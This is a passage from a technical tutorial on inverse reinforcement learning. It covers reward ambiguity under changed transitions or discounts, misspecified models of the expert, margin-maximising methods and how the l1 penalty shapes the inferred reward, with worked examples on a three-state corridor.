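The table assumes that the learner uses the reward in the environment where it was learned. If the transitions or the discount change, rewards that agreed on the best policy can disagree. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that may depend on the successor state, and show that for any true reward, we can pick any expected reward for each state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments. Some reward function then has exactly these expected rewards in the new environment and differs from the true reward only by redistribution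 in the old one. This affects every data source that can be computed from the Q-function, including all three experts in the table.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid on which the agent can go up, down, left or right. An agent that goes right is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up to the right or diagonally down to the right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another might give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both give the opposite rewards for the mirrored moves to the left, they give the same expected reward for every action, so behaviour on the slippery grid can't distinguish them, however much of it we observe. On a grid without slipping, an agent that goes right always lands directly to the right, so the best direction is right under the first reward function and left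 under the second.

To show the effect of changing the discount, they use an example in which the agent can go from s0 to s2 directly or through s1. They add γX to the reward for moving from s0 to s1 and subtract X from the reward for moving from s1 to s2. This is potential shaping, so it doesn't change the optimal policy at the original discount γ. At a different discount γ′, the return of the route through s1 rises by (γ − γ′)X. If γ is 0.9, γ′ is 0.89 and X is 1,000, it rises by 10, which may be enough to change which route is optimal.

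They also measure the disagreement on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, the maximum. After any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some rewards that fit the same behaviour are as far as 1 apart in the new environment. The same is true after any change in the discount, provided the agent's actions affect where it goes.

These are worst cases, and the smaller the change in the environment, the more extreme the rewards have to be. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability, and the chance of A then rises to 51%. To shift the action's expected reward by 1 in the new environment without changing it in the old one, we have to add 50 to the reward for A and subtract 50 from the reward for B. Limiting the size of rewards would rule out much of this. Attaching rewards only to states would too, since it removes redistribution altogether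 and, in the corridor, all shaping except constants. Neither restriction resolves the ambiguity that an optimal expert leaves, because (0.2, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1) are both small rewards on states.

The later paper *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) treats transfer as a matter of degree. It considers entropy-maximising experts whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. Demonstrations in one environment identify some combinations of the weights but not others. The learned reward transfers to another environment if the combinations that matter there overlap sufficiently with those already identified. Demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity.

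The intended use of a reward also affects how to choose among the feasible ones. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes margin maximisation as a heuristic that is justified mainly when the aim is to imitate the expert. It instead proposes choosing the reward that minimises the average error over the feasible set.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

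So far we have assumed that the learner has a correct model of how the expert turns rewards into behaviour. Real people are neither optimal nor exactly Boltzmann-rational, so in practice this model is wrong, or misspecified. Skalse and Abate call a model robust to a particular error if every reward that explains the data under the wrong model is equivalent to the true one. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies the same way.

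The assumption of a perfectly optimal expert is not robust to any error. In the corridor, an expert who slipped once in a hundred times in state 2 left only constant rewards feasible. The Boltzmann model is much more robust if the aim is only to find the best policy, because it tolerates any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. For the full ranking of policies, it tolerates only a wrong value of β, and the maximum causal entropy model tolerates only a wrong weight on the randomness bonus. In the corridor, a learner who believes that β is 2 when it is really 4 doubles all the gaps and infers (0, 0, 2). This is the true reward on a different scale, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

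A wrong discount is more serious. If the learner gets β right but assumes a discount of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same behaviour leads it to infer a reward of roughly (0.22, 0, 0.56) plus a constant. State 1 then looks better than state 2, although the expert values them equally, and no rescaling can correct this.

Skalse and Abate prove that errors of this kind can be large even when the learner's discount or transition probabilities are only slightly wrong. On their scale, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 from the true one. Suppose the learner assumes the wrong transitions. If we test the inferred reward in an environment other than the expert's, two possible true rewards that are almost 1 apart there would have produced the same data, so whichever reward the learner picks must be about 0.5 or more from one of them. If we test it in the expert's own environment, that environment differs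 from the one the learner assumed, so the rewards that fit the data under the learner's assumptions are up to 1 apart.

The proof again relies on rewards that may depend on the successor state. In the corridor, with rewards on states, a learner who assumes a discount of 0.51 infers about (0.01, 0, 0.98), which is nearly right. Their finding that no continuous model of the expert, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, is robust to small disturbances of the observed policy also calls for caution, because the proof uses rewards very close to zero. Two experts with opposite tiny rewards both act almost at random, so a slight disturbance can turn one's policy into the other's. Experts who care about their task are unlikely to have such rewards.

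Steinhardt and Evans give more concrete examples of errors in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Someone walks to a café without knowing it is closed. A learner that assumes people know everything relevant will conclude that this person wanted a walk. They also simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. After she has waited six days, a learner that assumes she is optimal apart from random noise is very confident that she cares less about finishing than about avoiding the work. When she does finish, its estimate returns to about where it started, because it attributes the whole sequence to noise. A learner that also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to the immediate present, never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

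Checking predictions may not expose such errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring job for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring jobs correctly predicts their behavior on 99% of the days. A model that includes the real goal but gets some details wrong could easily score lower.

Villin and colleagues find a more gradual effect in their setting. Their transfer guarantees still hold if the learner assumes the wrong level of randomness in the expert's choices, but with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal under the assumed model.

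## How does maximising the margin choose one reward?

The feasible set rules out some rewards, but the learner still needs a way to choose among the rest. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell choose the reward that gives the largest gap in value between the expert's actions and the next-best actions.

### The objective

In each state, the learner takes the Q-value of the expert's action a1, subtracts the Q-value of the best rival action, and adds up these differences over all states:

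Σ_s [Q(s, a1) − max_{a ≠ a1} Q(s, a)]

It then looks for the feasible reward that maximises the total. Only the gap between the expert's action and the next-best action counts, so making a terrible action even worse doesn't increase the total.

As in the optimality condition, R(s) cancels, and the usual linear programme also leaves out the factor γ. Apart from a change of sign, Zhu and colleagues state the problem like this, with P_a(i) standing for row i of P_a:

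maximise Σ_i min_{a ≠ a1} (P_a1(i) − P_a(i))(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R

subject to (P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every rival action a, and −R_max ≤ R(s) ≤ R_max for every state s.

Without a penalty, leaving out γ doesn't change which reward is chosen, because it only divides the total by γ. With a penalty, it changes the effect of the penalty weight. A weight of λ with margins measured in Q-values has the same effect as a weight of λ/γ with γ left out.

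The minimum in the objective is not linear, but it can be put in linear form by adding one unknown t_i per state. Each t_i must be no larger than the margin over any rival action in state i. The programme maximises the sum of the t_i, so each one rises to the smallest of those margins. With n states and k actions, the programme has 2nk inequalities. Zhu and colleagues use a grid of 256 cells with five actions, which gives 2,560 inequalities, and report a running time of 1.65 seconds.

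### Why the rewards need a bound

Doubling every reward doubles every margin. In the corridor, the reward (0, 0, 1) scores 3, (0, 0, 2) scores 6 and (0, 0, 1000) scores 3,000. All of them are feasible, so without a limit on the size of the rewards, no reward has the highest score. The bound R_max sets this limit.

The value of R_max is arbitrary. Multiplying it by ten also multiplies the best reward by ten and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so Zhu and colleagues tell users to pick any positive number. A margin is therefore meaningful only relative to R_max. For example, a margin of 3 when R_max is 1 is equivalent to a margin of 300 when R_max is 100.

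The bound doesn't help choose a reward if the only feasible rewards are constant, as for the corridor expert who goes right, left and right. Every feasible reward then has a margin of zero, so the solver returns whichever one it reaches first.

### The corridor without a penalty

For the expert who always goes right, adding the three margins gives

m1 + m2 + m3 = −2R1 − R2 + 3R3

The coefficients add up to zero because a constant reward makes every margin zero. With R_max = 1, we can maximise the sum by setting each reward separately. We set R1 and R2 to −1 because their coefficients are negative, and R3 to 1 because its coefficient is positive. The resulting reward, (−1, −1, 1), has margins of 1, 3 and 2, which are all positive, so it satisfies the optimality conditions.

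Every reward is at its bound, although nothing in the expert's behaviour suggests such extreme values. They arise because linear programmes have their optimal points at corners of the feasible region. At a corner of this problem, each reward is either at a bound or fixed by a tie in value between the expert's action and another action.

The extreme values do less harm than they seem to, because behaviour never determines the reward's scale or an added constant. Zhu and colleagues mention that a learner who knows the rewards are not negative can require them to lie between 0 and R_max. The reward chosen for the corridor is then (0, 0, 1). Doubling this reward and subtracting 1 from every state gives (−1, −1, 1), so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

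More importantly, (−1, −1, 1) makes states 1 and 2 equally bad, which the expert's behaviour doesn't support either. Suppose again that we draw the three rewards independently from the same normal distribution and keep the draws for which always going right is optimal. We keep every draw with R1 < R2 < R3 and half of those with R2 < R1 < R3. State 2 is therefore better than state 1 for two thirds of these experts and worse for the other third, but the learner gives both states the same reward in every case. If state 3 became unavailable, the learner could not predict which of the other two states the expert would choose.

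The choice also depends on how many states the model contains. Suppose the corridor has several entrances instead of a single state 1. In each of them, going right leads to state 2 and going left leaves the agent where it is. Going left from state 2 leads to the first entrance. The expert still always goes right. The best reward is −1 for every entrance and 1 for state 3, but the reward for state 2 varies:

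| Number of entrances | Sum of margins if R2 = −1 | Sum of margins if R2 = 1 | Best R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | anything from −1 to 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 1 |

Raising the reward in state 2 widens the margin at every entrance but narrows the margins in states 2 and 3. With enough entrances, the widening outweighs the narrowing, and the inferred reward for state 2 jumps from the lowest possible value to the highest, although the expert's behaviour in states 2 and 3 has not changed. With exactly three entrances, the rule does not single out one reward.

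With four entrances, the margin in state 3 is zero, so staying there is no better for the expert than stepping back to state 2. This can happen because the rule maximises the sum of the margins over all states, which can be large even when one margin is zero. Other rewards would make the expert's action strictly better in every state, but they give a smaller sum.

Something similar may have happened in a test by Zhu and colleagues. They computed the optimal policy for a known reward on their grid, then inferred a reward from that policy with R_max = 100 and an l1 penalty. The cosine similarity between the two rewards was 0.85, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The optimal policy for the inferred reward matched the original policy in 94% of the cells. Since the constraints require the original action to be optimal in every cell, another action must have tied with it in the remaining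 15 or so, or come close enough that rounding affected the choice. Either the sum or the penalty could have produced these ties.

### Margins between whole policies

The state-by-state objective requires the expert's complete policy. Ng and Russell's third algorithm works from recorded trajectories and compares the values of whole policies instead. As The Gradient describes it, the learner estimates the expert's value by averaging over the trajectories and starts with one random policy for comparison. It solves a linear programme for the feature weights that give the expert the largest lead in value over the comparison policies found so far. Then it computes a good policy for those weights, adds it to the comparison policies and repeats.

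Abbeel and Ng turned this loop into a method with a guarantee. In each round, the learner looks for weights w that solve

maximise t subject to w · μ_E ≥ w · μ_j + t for every rival j, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1

where μ_E and μ_j are the discounted feature totals of the expert and of rival j. The number t is the margin between the expert and the best rival. A limit on the l2 norm, or length, of w takes over the job of R_max, so the problem is no longer a linear programme. It is the same problem that a support vector machine solves when it separates two groups of points by the widest possible strip. One group contains only the expert's totals and the other contains those of the rivals.

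The learner then computes the optimal policy for w and adds it to the rivals, which makes the next margin harder to achieve. The loop ends when t falls to some small number ε or below. No weights of length 1 or less then put the expert more than ε ahead of every rival, so whatever the expert's true weights are, at least one of the policies found is within ε of the expert's value. The designer can pick a good policy by inspection, or the learner can choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature totals within ε of the expert's.

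Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features and does not depend on the number of states. The expert doesn't have to be optimal. If the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the learner's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest error in any state.

The guarantee covers only the policy, and the corridor shows how far off the reward can be. Suppose the expert starts in state 1, there is one feature per state, and the first rival always goes left. The expert's discounted totals are (1, 0.5, 0.5) and the rival's are (2, 0, 0). The best weights point along the expert's totals minus the rival's, so they are (−0.82, 0.41, 0.41), with a margin of 1.22. These weights give states 2 and 3 the same reward, so stepping back and forth between them is as good as staying in state 3. If the solver breaks the tie by going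 right, it has found the expert's policy and the loop ends. If it steps back and forth, the loop needs another round, with weights of about (−0.15, −0.62, 0.77), before it finds the expert's policy.

Both runs end with a perfect copy of the expert but produce different rewards, and the shorter run's reward gives no incentive to stay in state 3. The loop is designed to shrink the margin to zero, so the margin can't help identify the right weights.

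Abbeel and Ng's tests on a 128 by 128 grid reflect the same priority. They measured how far the learner's feature totals were from the expert's, and the value of the best policy found. A simpler version of the algorithm, which replaces the support vector step with a geometric projection, got close to the expert's totals slightly faster.

### Margins that grow with the mistake

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) let the required margin depend on how bad the rival is. They wanted robots to learn from a few demonstrated routes how to plan their own routes across new terrain. A loss function measures how far a route departs from the demonstrated one, for example by counting the places it visits that the demonstrator did not. The demonstrated route must beat each rival by at least the rival's loss, so the required margin is small for a route that strays by one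 cell and large for a route through a building.

Their problem is

minimise ½‖w‖² + a charge for violations

subject to: value of the demonstration + violation ≥ value of each rival + loss of that rival.

Here the margin is fixed and the learner minimises the size of the weights, so they need no separate bound. The zero reward scores every alternative the same as the demonstration, so it violates the margin and incurs a penalty for every demonstration that has an alternative with a positive loss. The penalty also allows for imperfect demonstrators, since the learner may accept a few violations instead of distorting the weights to avoid them.

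In the corridor, suppose a policy's loss is the discounted number of times it goes left, starting from state 1. Always going left then has a loss of 2, and going right until state 3 and then stepping back and forth has a loss of ⅓. If we allow no violations, the shortest weights that satisfy every constraint are (−4/3, −1/3, 5/3), which give margins of 2, 4 and 2 in the three states. With this loss, the constraints amount to requiring a Q-value gap of at least 1 in every state, and the gap is exactly 1 in states 1 and 3. Apart from scale and a constant, these weights are the reward that maximises the smallest margin instead of their sum. For R_max = 1, that reward is (−1, −⅓, 1).

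To solve large problems, Ratliff and colleagues avoid writing out the constraints. The learner adds the loss to the current rewards, which gives mistakes extra reward, and uses a fast route planner to find the best route under these altered rewards. It then compares the route's feature totals with the demonstrator's, raises the weights of features that the demonstrator used more and lowers the others. The l2 penalty shrinks all the weights a little in each step. Training with the added loss leaves some room for error, because a learner that avoids mistakes despite their extra reward should avoid them more easily once that reward is removed.

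Ratliff and colleagues gave the learner a satellite image and a single demonstrated route. After a demonstration that followed a road, the learner planned routes along roads in a part of the map it had not seen, and after one that kept to the trees, it planned routes under cover. The researchers also tested the method on laser measurements of terrain and compared it with a classifier that predicts the demonstrator's next step directly. The classifier typically predicted 70% to 85% of steps correctly, but its routes matched the demonstrations poorly because small errors can lead a robot far from its route. Planning with learned rewards produced better routes.

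The guarantee covers a learner that receives planning problems one at a time, plans a route for each and then sees the correct route. If some weights w* would have fully met every margin, the total loss over n problems grows at most in proportion to ‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)). The bound on the average loss per problem therefore falls about sevenfold between 100 problems and 10,000. The bound is looser for a task that needs large weights to meet the margins, because such a task has only a thin separation between good and bad routes.

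Ratliff and colleagues learn weights only to make a planner imitate the demonstrations, and they don't claim to recover the expert's reward. They describe their method as agnostic about whether a real reward function exists, and contrast it with feature matching, which assumes that the expert acts almost optimally in some decision process. Their satellite experiment had no true reward to compare the weights with.

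### A game against the reward

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, start from a weakness of feature matching. A learner that matches the feature totals of a bad expert will be about as bad as the expert. They let the learner do better by treating the problem as a game with two players. The learner picks a policy, or a random mixture of policies, and an opponent picks the feature weights. The learner wants to maximise its lead over the expert, and the opponent wants to minimise it:

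v* = max_ψ min_w [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E]

where ψ is the learner's mixture and μ(ψ) its feature totals. The opponent is looking for the reward that puts the expert furthest ahead of the learner, so this is margin maximisation again. The difference lies in the limit on the weights, which must not be negative and must add up to 1.

By von Neumann's minmax theorem, v* is the same if the opponent chooses first. The learner can then respond with the best policy for the chosen weights, which is at least as good as the expert's, so v* is at least zero. The learner's policy is therefore at least as good as the expert's under any weights the opponent could have chosen, including the true ones.

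Syed and Schapire approximate the solution with a loop. The weights start equal. In each round the learner computes the best policy for the current weights, and reduces the weights of the features on which this policy does well compared with the expert. The result is a mixture that picks one of these policies at random. Its value is at least the expert's plus v*, minus a small error. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features, much more slowly than in Abbeel and Ng's method. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* later showed how to replace such a mixture with a single policy that earns the same expected reward.

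They tested the game method in a driving simulator whose three features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast without caring about collisions and had 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's projection method copied this rate, while the game method's policy drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. The projection method reproduced this expert's 2.23 collisions per second, while the game method's policy drove at medium speed without collisions.

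These improvements come from the rule that weights can't be negative, so the designer has to know whether each feature is good or bad. The method can then ignore an expert who seems to like collisions. If the designer is wrong about a feature, the opponent can't choose the true weights, and the guarantee no longer applies. Syed and Schapire advise designers who are unsure of a feature's sign to include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, so the method goes back to copying the expert.

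The weights are even less informative about the expert's reward than those of the other methods. Consider the corridor with one feature per state. Every policy spends a total discounted time of 2 in the three states, so a policy that spends more time in one state must spend less in another. The opponent could put all its weight on a state where the learner spends less time than the expert, which forces the learner to match the expert's totals exactly. But (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) is also among the opponent's best choices, because under a constant reward the learner's lead over the expert is zero whatever policy it follows. So the game produces the right policy but allows a degenerate reward, under which all policies are equally good.

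### Are large margins a good reason to believe a reward?

The simplest argument for maximising the margin is that it rules out degenerate rewards whenever another reward explains the expert's behaviour better. Zero and constant rewards score zero, and rewards that barely separate the expert's action from the alternatives score low compared with others of the same size. We also usually assume that experts act as they do for a reason, and under a reward with large margins they would get less reward by acting differently.

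Ratliff and colleagues also justify wide margins by their robustness, which we can measure in the corridor. If every reward may be off by up to δ, the margins in states 1, 2 and 3 change by at most 2δ, 3δ and 2δ. The reward (−1, −1, 1) keeps the expert policy optimal for any errors smaller than 0.5. For (0.001, 0, 0.002), which leaves the expert indifferent in state 1, an arbitrarily small error can make another policy better. This is a good reason to prefer wide margins if the learner has to approximate the reward, for example with a limited set of features. But it supports maximising the smallest margin more than maximising the sum. The reward (−1, −⅓, 1) has a lower sum of margins, 5⅓ instead of 6, but tolerates errors of up to two thirds.

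However, the fact that wide margins protect the copied policy is no reason to think that the expert's own reward has them, and often it doesn't. A commuter who always takes the same one of two routes may save only a minute by doing so, but a learner that maximises the margin will attribute to this person the strongest preference that the reward bound permits. It would infer the same reward for a commuter who avoids the other route because it is dangerous, since it sees the same policy in the same environment. The two commuters differ in how much they would give up to keep their route, and the learner sets that amount as high as it can.

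An expert's occasional mistakes would give some evidence about the real gaps, but the original margin objective can't use it because its input is a single action per state.

Ng and Russell call their rules "natural heuristics" for finding a reward that "maximally differentiates" the observed policy from worse ones, and according to The Gradient, they note that other heuristics may be useful too. More recent work often postpones the choice of a single reward. *Offline Inverse RL*, by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, describes and contributes to a line of research that first estimates the whole feasible set.

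## What does the l1 penalty do, step by step?

In the corridor, maximising the margins pushed every reward to its bound. Ng and Russell's objective also includes the l1 penalty, which favours small rewards. The Gradient compares this to regularisation in supervised learning, where a penalty on large weights keeps a model simple. Because Ng and Russell's penalty uses the l1 norm, it also sets many rewards to exactly zero.

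### The full problem

The learner subtracts λ times the l1 norm from the summed margins and keeps the same optimality constraints and reward bound:

maximise Σ_i min_{a ≠ a1} (P_a1(i) − P_a(i))(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R − λ‖R‖₁

At λ = 2, for example, a unit of reward in a state improves the objective only if it adds more than 2 to the summed margins.

Parr's version of the first term sums the differences over all rival actions instead of taking only the best rival in each state. This makes the term linear, but the term also increases when a terrible action becomes even worse. In the corridor each state has only one rival action, so the two versions agree.

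### The problem as a linear programme

The linear programme uses one helper unknown, t_i, for the margin in each state and another, u_i, for the size of its reward. With R_max = 1, the corridor problem becomes:

maximise t1 + t2 + t3 − λ(u1 + u2 + u3), subject to

- t1 ≤ −R1 + R2/2 + R3/2
- t2 ≤ −R1 − R2/2 + 3R3/2
- t3 ≤ R3 − R2
- the right-hand side of each of these three inequalities ≥ 0
- u_i ≥ R_i and u_i ≥ −R_i for each state
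- −1 ≤ R_i ≤ 1 for each state

The solver raises each t_i to the margin and lowers each u_i to |R_i|. It lowers u_i only because the objective subtracts the penalty. If the objective added the penalty instead, to favour large rewards, the solver would raise u_i without limit.

The corridor programme has 9 unknowns and 18 inequalities. With n states and k actions, there are 3n unknowns and 2n(k + 1) inequalities. Matthew Alger's code, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), builds these inequalities as one large matrix. Zhu and colleagues pass the absolute values to CVXPY, a Python library that converts them into inequalities automatically, and their whole programme takes about 25 lines.

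This formulation has the advantage of being convex, so a solver finds the best possible score and can prove that no reward does better. Most other IRL methods gradually improve a starting guess and may stop at different rewards on different runs. This is a practical problem for neuroscientists and psychologists, who infer the rewards behind an animal's behaviour and then plan further experiments around them. However, the proof covers only the score, so if several rewards share the best score, two solvers can still return different ones.

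### Why some rewards become exactly zero

Suppose that a reward of x in one state adds c·x to the summed margins, and the l1 penalty subtracts λ|x| from the score. If c = 3 and λ = 1, each unit of positive reward raises the score by 3 − 1 = 2, so the solver raises x to its upper bound. If c = 0.5 and λ = 1, each unit above zero lowers the score by 0.5 and each unit below zero lowers it by 1.5, so the solver leaves x at exactly zero.

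The l1 penalty sets some rewards to exactly zero because |x| has a kink there. Moving a reward away from zero raises the penalty by λ per unit, however small the move, so the reward stays at zero if the move improves the rest of the objective by less than λ per unit. A squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so it would leave a small reward in place.

The lasso, a form of regression that Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, uses the same kink, but its penalty also shrinks the numbers it doesn't set to zero. Suppose we fit a single number x to an observation b by minimising ½(x − b)² + λ|x|, with λ = 1. An observation of 0.5 gives x = 0, and an observation of 3 gives x = 2. The second estimate stops at 2 because each equal step towards 3 improves the fit by less than the one before, and beyond 2 the improvement is smaller than the increase in the penalty.

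Summed margins, by contrast, change at a constant rate as a reward grows. In the corridor they equal −2R1 − R2 + 3R3, so the tenth unit of reward in state 3 adds as much as the first. If the first unit adds more than its penalty of λ, so does every other unit, up to the bound. The penalty therefore determines which states have a reward, but doesn't shrink those rewards. A state keeps its reward if its coefficient is larger than λ in absolute value, and the reward has the same sign as the coefficient.

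This rule is only a guide in larger problems. When a state has several rival actions, the best rival can change as the rewards change, which changes the coefficients. The optimality constraints can also tie the rewards of different states together. Some rewards may then end up between zero and the bound.

### The corridor as λ rises

The coefficients −2, −1 and 3 divide the possible penalty weights into four ranges:

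| λ | Reward (R1, R2, R3) | Margins in states 1, 2, 3 | Sum of margins | l1 norm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | (−1, −1, 1) | 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 − 3λ |
| between 1 and 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1.5, 2.5, 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 − 2λ |
| between 2 and 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5, 1.5, 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 − λ |
| above 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

State 2 loses its reward first because it has the smallest coefficient, then state 1, then state 3. No margin is ever negative, so the optimality constraints have no effect here.

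We can check any row by hand. At λ = 2.5, the score is (−2R1 − 2.5|R1|) + (−R2 − 2.5|R2|) + (3R3 − 2.5|R3|). The first two brackets are at most 0, and the third is at most 0.5 because R3 is at most 1. The reward (0, 0, 1) scores 0.5, so no other reward can score higher. A solver proves optimality in a similar way.

A larger λ does not always produce a reward that implies simpler preferences for the expert. Below λ = 1, the learner infers that states 1 and 2 are equally bad. Between 1 and 2, it infers that state 2 is better than state 1, and above 2 it treats them as equal again. The rewards below 1 and above 2, (−1, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), rank all policies identically, so raising λ changes the learner's ranking and then restores it, even though the expert's behaviour stays the same.

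At the boundaries between the ranges of λ, the optimal reward is not unique. At λ = 1, every reward (−1, R2, 1) with R2 between −1 and 0 scores 3. At λ = 2, every reward (R1, 0, 1) with R1 between −1 and 0 scores 1. At λ = 3, every reward (0, 0, R3) with R3 between 0 and 1 scores 0, the same as the zero reward. A solver that moves from corner to corner will return one end of the interval, and one that works through the interior will usually return a point in the middle. Such ties may be more common than they seem, because small deterministic environments tend to have round coefficients and people tend to choose round penalty weights.

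Away from these values, the penalty breaks ties that the margin alone does not. In the corridor with three entrances, where any reward in state 2 from −1 to 1 was equally good, any positive λ makes that reward zero. The penalty also makes the reward in state 2 rise more gradually as entrances are added, instead of jumping from −1 to 1. At λ = 0.75, it is −1 with one entrance, 0 with two, three or four, and 1 with five.

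The boundaries also depend on the discount γ, because the three coefficients are −2, −2γ and 2(1 + γ). With γ = 0.9, they are −2, −1.8 and 3.8, so the reward (−1, 0, 1) is optimal only for λ between 1.8 and 2. With γ = 0.2, they are −2, −0.4 and 2.4, and the same reward is optimal for λ between 0.4 and 2. The reward bound does not affect the boundaries. With R_max = 100, the corridor rewards are a hundred times larger, but each state loses its reward at the same λ.

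### When the whole reward collapses

In the corridor, the reward in state 3 stays at its bound until λ reaches 3, then drops straight to zero. Ng and Russell noticed that this happens in general. Skanda Vaidyanath's review of their paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes a "phase transition" at some value λ0, below which the best reward stays well away from zero and above which it is zero everywhere.

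The chosen reward drops abruptly to zero because the margins and the penalty both scale with the reward. Doubling a reward doubles its score, so if some feasible reward has a positive score, the solver scales it up until one of its entries reaches R_max. If no feasible reward has a positive score, zero is the best available. The largest entry of the chosen reward is therefore always R_max or zero, except in a tie at λ0 itself.

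Zhu and colleagues derive a value of λ at which zero is certain to be optimal. The idea is to bound the summed margins by a multiple of the l1 norm. In the corridor,

−2R1 − R2 + 3R3 ≤ 2|R1| + |R2| + 3|R3| ≤ 3‖R‖₁

If λ is at least 3, the penalty on any reward is at least as large as its gain from the margins. No reward can therefore score higher than the zero reward, which scores zero.

With several rival actions there is one more step. The objective counts the smallest margin in each state, which is never larger than the margin over any particular rival, or than a weighted average of the margins over several rivals. We can therefore pick a rival or an average in every state, add up the margins and get a weighted sum of the rewards that is at least as large as the true total. The largest coefficient in that sum, ignoring signs, is a value of λ that forces the reward to zero. Each way of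 picking rivals gives such a value, and the smallest of them all is what Zhu and colleagues call λ_max:

λ_max = min_z ‖z‖∞

Here z ranges over the subgradients of the margin term at R = 0. At a kink, several slopes can fit a function, and each one is a subgradient. In this problem, each way of picking or averaging the rivals gives a subgradient.

Suppose we add a third action, "wait", to the corridor. In states 1 and 3 it duplicates an existing action, so we can ignore it there. In state 2 it is a new rival, and the margin over it is V3 − V2 = R3 − R2. If we pick "left" as the rival in state 2, the coefficients are −2, −1 and 3 as before, and the bound is 3. If we pick "wait", they are −1, −1.5 and 2.5, and the bound is 2.5. No average of the two gives a smaller bound, so λ_max is 2.5. The expert's behavior hasn't changed, but adding an action it never uses has lowered the penalty weight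 at which its inferred reward becomes zero.

The derivation shows that the zero reward is optimal whenever λ is at least λ_max. A smaller λ may also make it optimal, because the bound covers all rewards, including those that violate the optimality constraints. The constraints may forbid the reward that is best for the objective, and then the reward collapses to zero at a λ below λ_max.

A small change to the corridor produces this gap. Add a second middle state, 2b, from which left leads to state 1 and right leads to state 3, and let no action lead into it. The expert goes left in states 1, 2 and 2b, but goes right in state 3, which keeps it there. Its margins are R1 − R2 in state 1, 2R1 − 2R3 in each of the middle states, and 2R3 − R1 − R2 in state 3. They add up to

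4R1 − 2R2 − 2R3

so λ_max is 4, the coefficient of state 1. But a reward in state 1 alone gives a margin of −1 in state 3, because an agent there would do better to set off for state 1. The constraints rule this reward out. To keep the expert in state 3, the learner also has to make state 2 unpleasant to cross, as with a reward of 1 in state 1, −1 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere. This has summed margins of 6 and an l1 norm of 2, which is 3 per unit.

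No feasible reward has a total margin above 3 per unit of l1 norm. The margin in state 3 can't be negative, so adding it to the total again can't lower it. The result is 3R1 − 3R2, which is at most 3‖R‖₁. The reward therefore collapses to zero at λ = 3, and someone who computed λ_max and chose 3.9 to stay below it would get the zero reward.

The rule about coefficients fails in the same example. At λ = 2.5, state 2 has a coefficient of only 2 in absolute value, but its reward stays at −1 because the expert policy would not be optimal without it. In this environment, the solver returns the same reward for every positive λ below 3.

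### Taking λ just below the collapse

The expert's behaviour gives no direct evidence about which λ to choose. Ng and Russell suggested making λ as large as possible without making the reward zero everywhere. Arthur Fischer explains their reasoning in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on three IRL methods. A large λ makes the reward zero in most states, so a value just below λ0 should yield the "simplest" reward that is not zero everywhere. In the corridor, this gives the reward (0, 0, 1).

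As λ approaches the value at which the reward collapses to zero, the penalty cancels almost all of the gain from the margins, and the last nonzero reward is the one with the largest summed margins per unit of l1 norm. The rule picks the "simplest" reward only in this sense. Ng and Russell treated small rewards as simple, and according to Vaidyanath they also planned to look for rewards that are easy to learn from. That is a different property, since an agent that learns by trial and error may find a single distant reward very hard to discover.

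Zhu's slides for a *Reinforcement Learning Journal Club* (2025) suggest setting λ equal to λ_max. At that exact value, zero is itself among the best rewards, so a solver may well return it. The paper by Zhu and colleagues recommends searching for a value slightly below instead, by bisection. The user supplies a lower and an upper limit for λ, and the program repeats these steps:

1. Solve the problem with λ halfway between the limits.
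2. If the best score is zero, to within a millionth, the reward has collapsed, so lower the upper limit to this λ.
3. If the score is above zero and the limits are close enough together, stop and return the reward.
4. Otherwise raise the lower limit to this λ.

For the corridor, suppose the limits start at 0 and 8 and the search stops when they are within 0.01 of each other. The program first tries 4, where the best score is zero, then 2, where it is 1, and then 3, where it is zero again. It then tries 2.5, 2.75 and so on, and stops at the eleventh attempt with λ ≈ 2.996 and the reward (0, 0, 1). CVXPY can treat λ as a parameter, so it doesn't have to set up the problem again for each attempt.

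The search tests actual solutions, so it finds the real point of collapse even where λ_max is too high. In the corridor with state 2b, it would settle just below 3 instead of 4. When the only feasible rewards are constant, as for the corridor expert who goes right, left and right, the best score is zero at every λ, so the published code keeps lowering the upper limit with no stopping condition. A limit on the number of attempts would make it stop.

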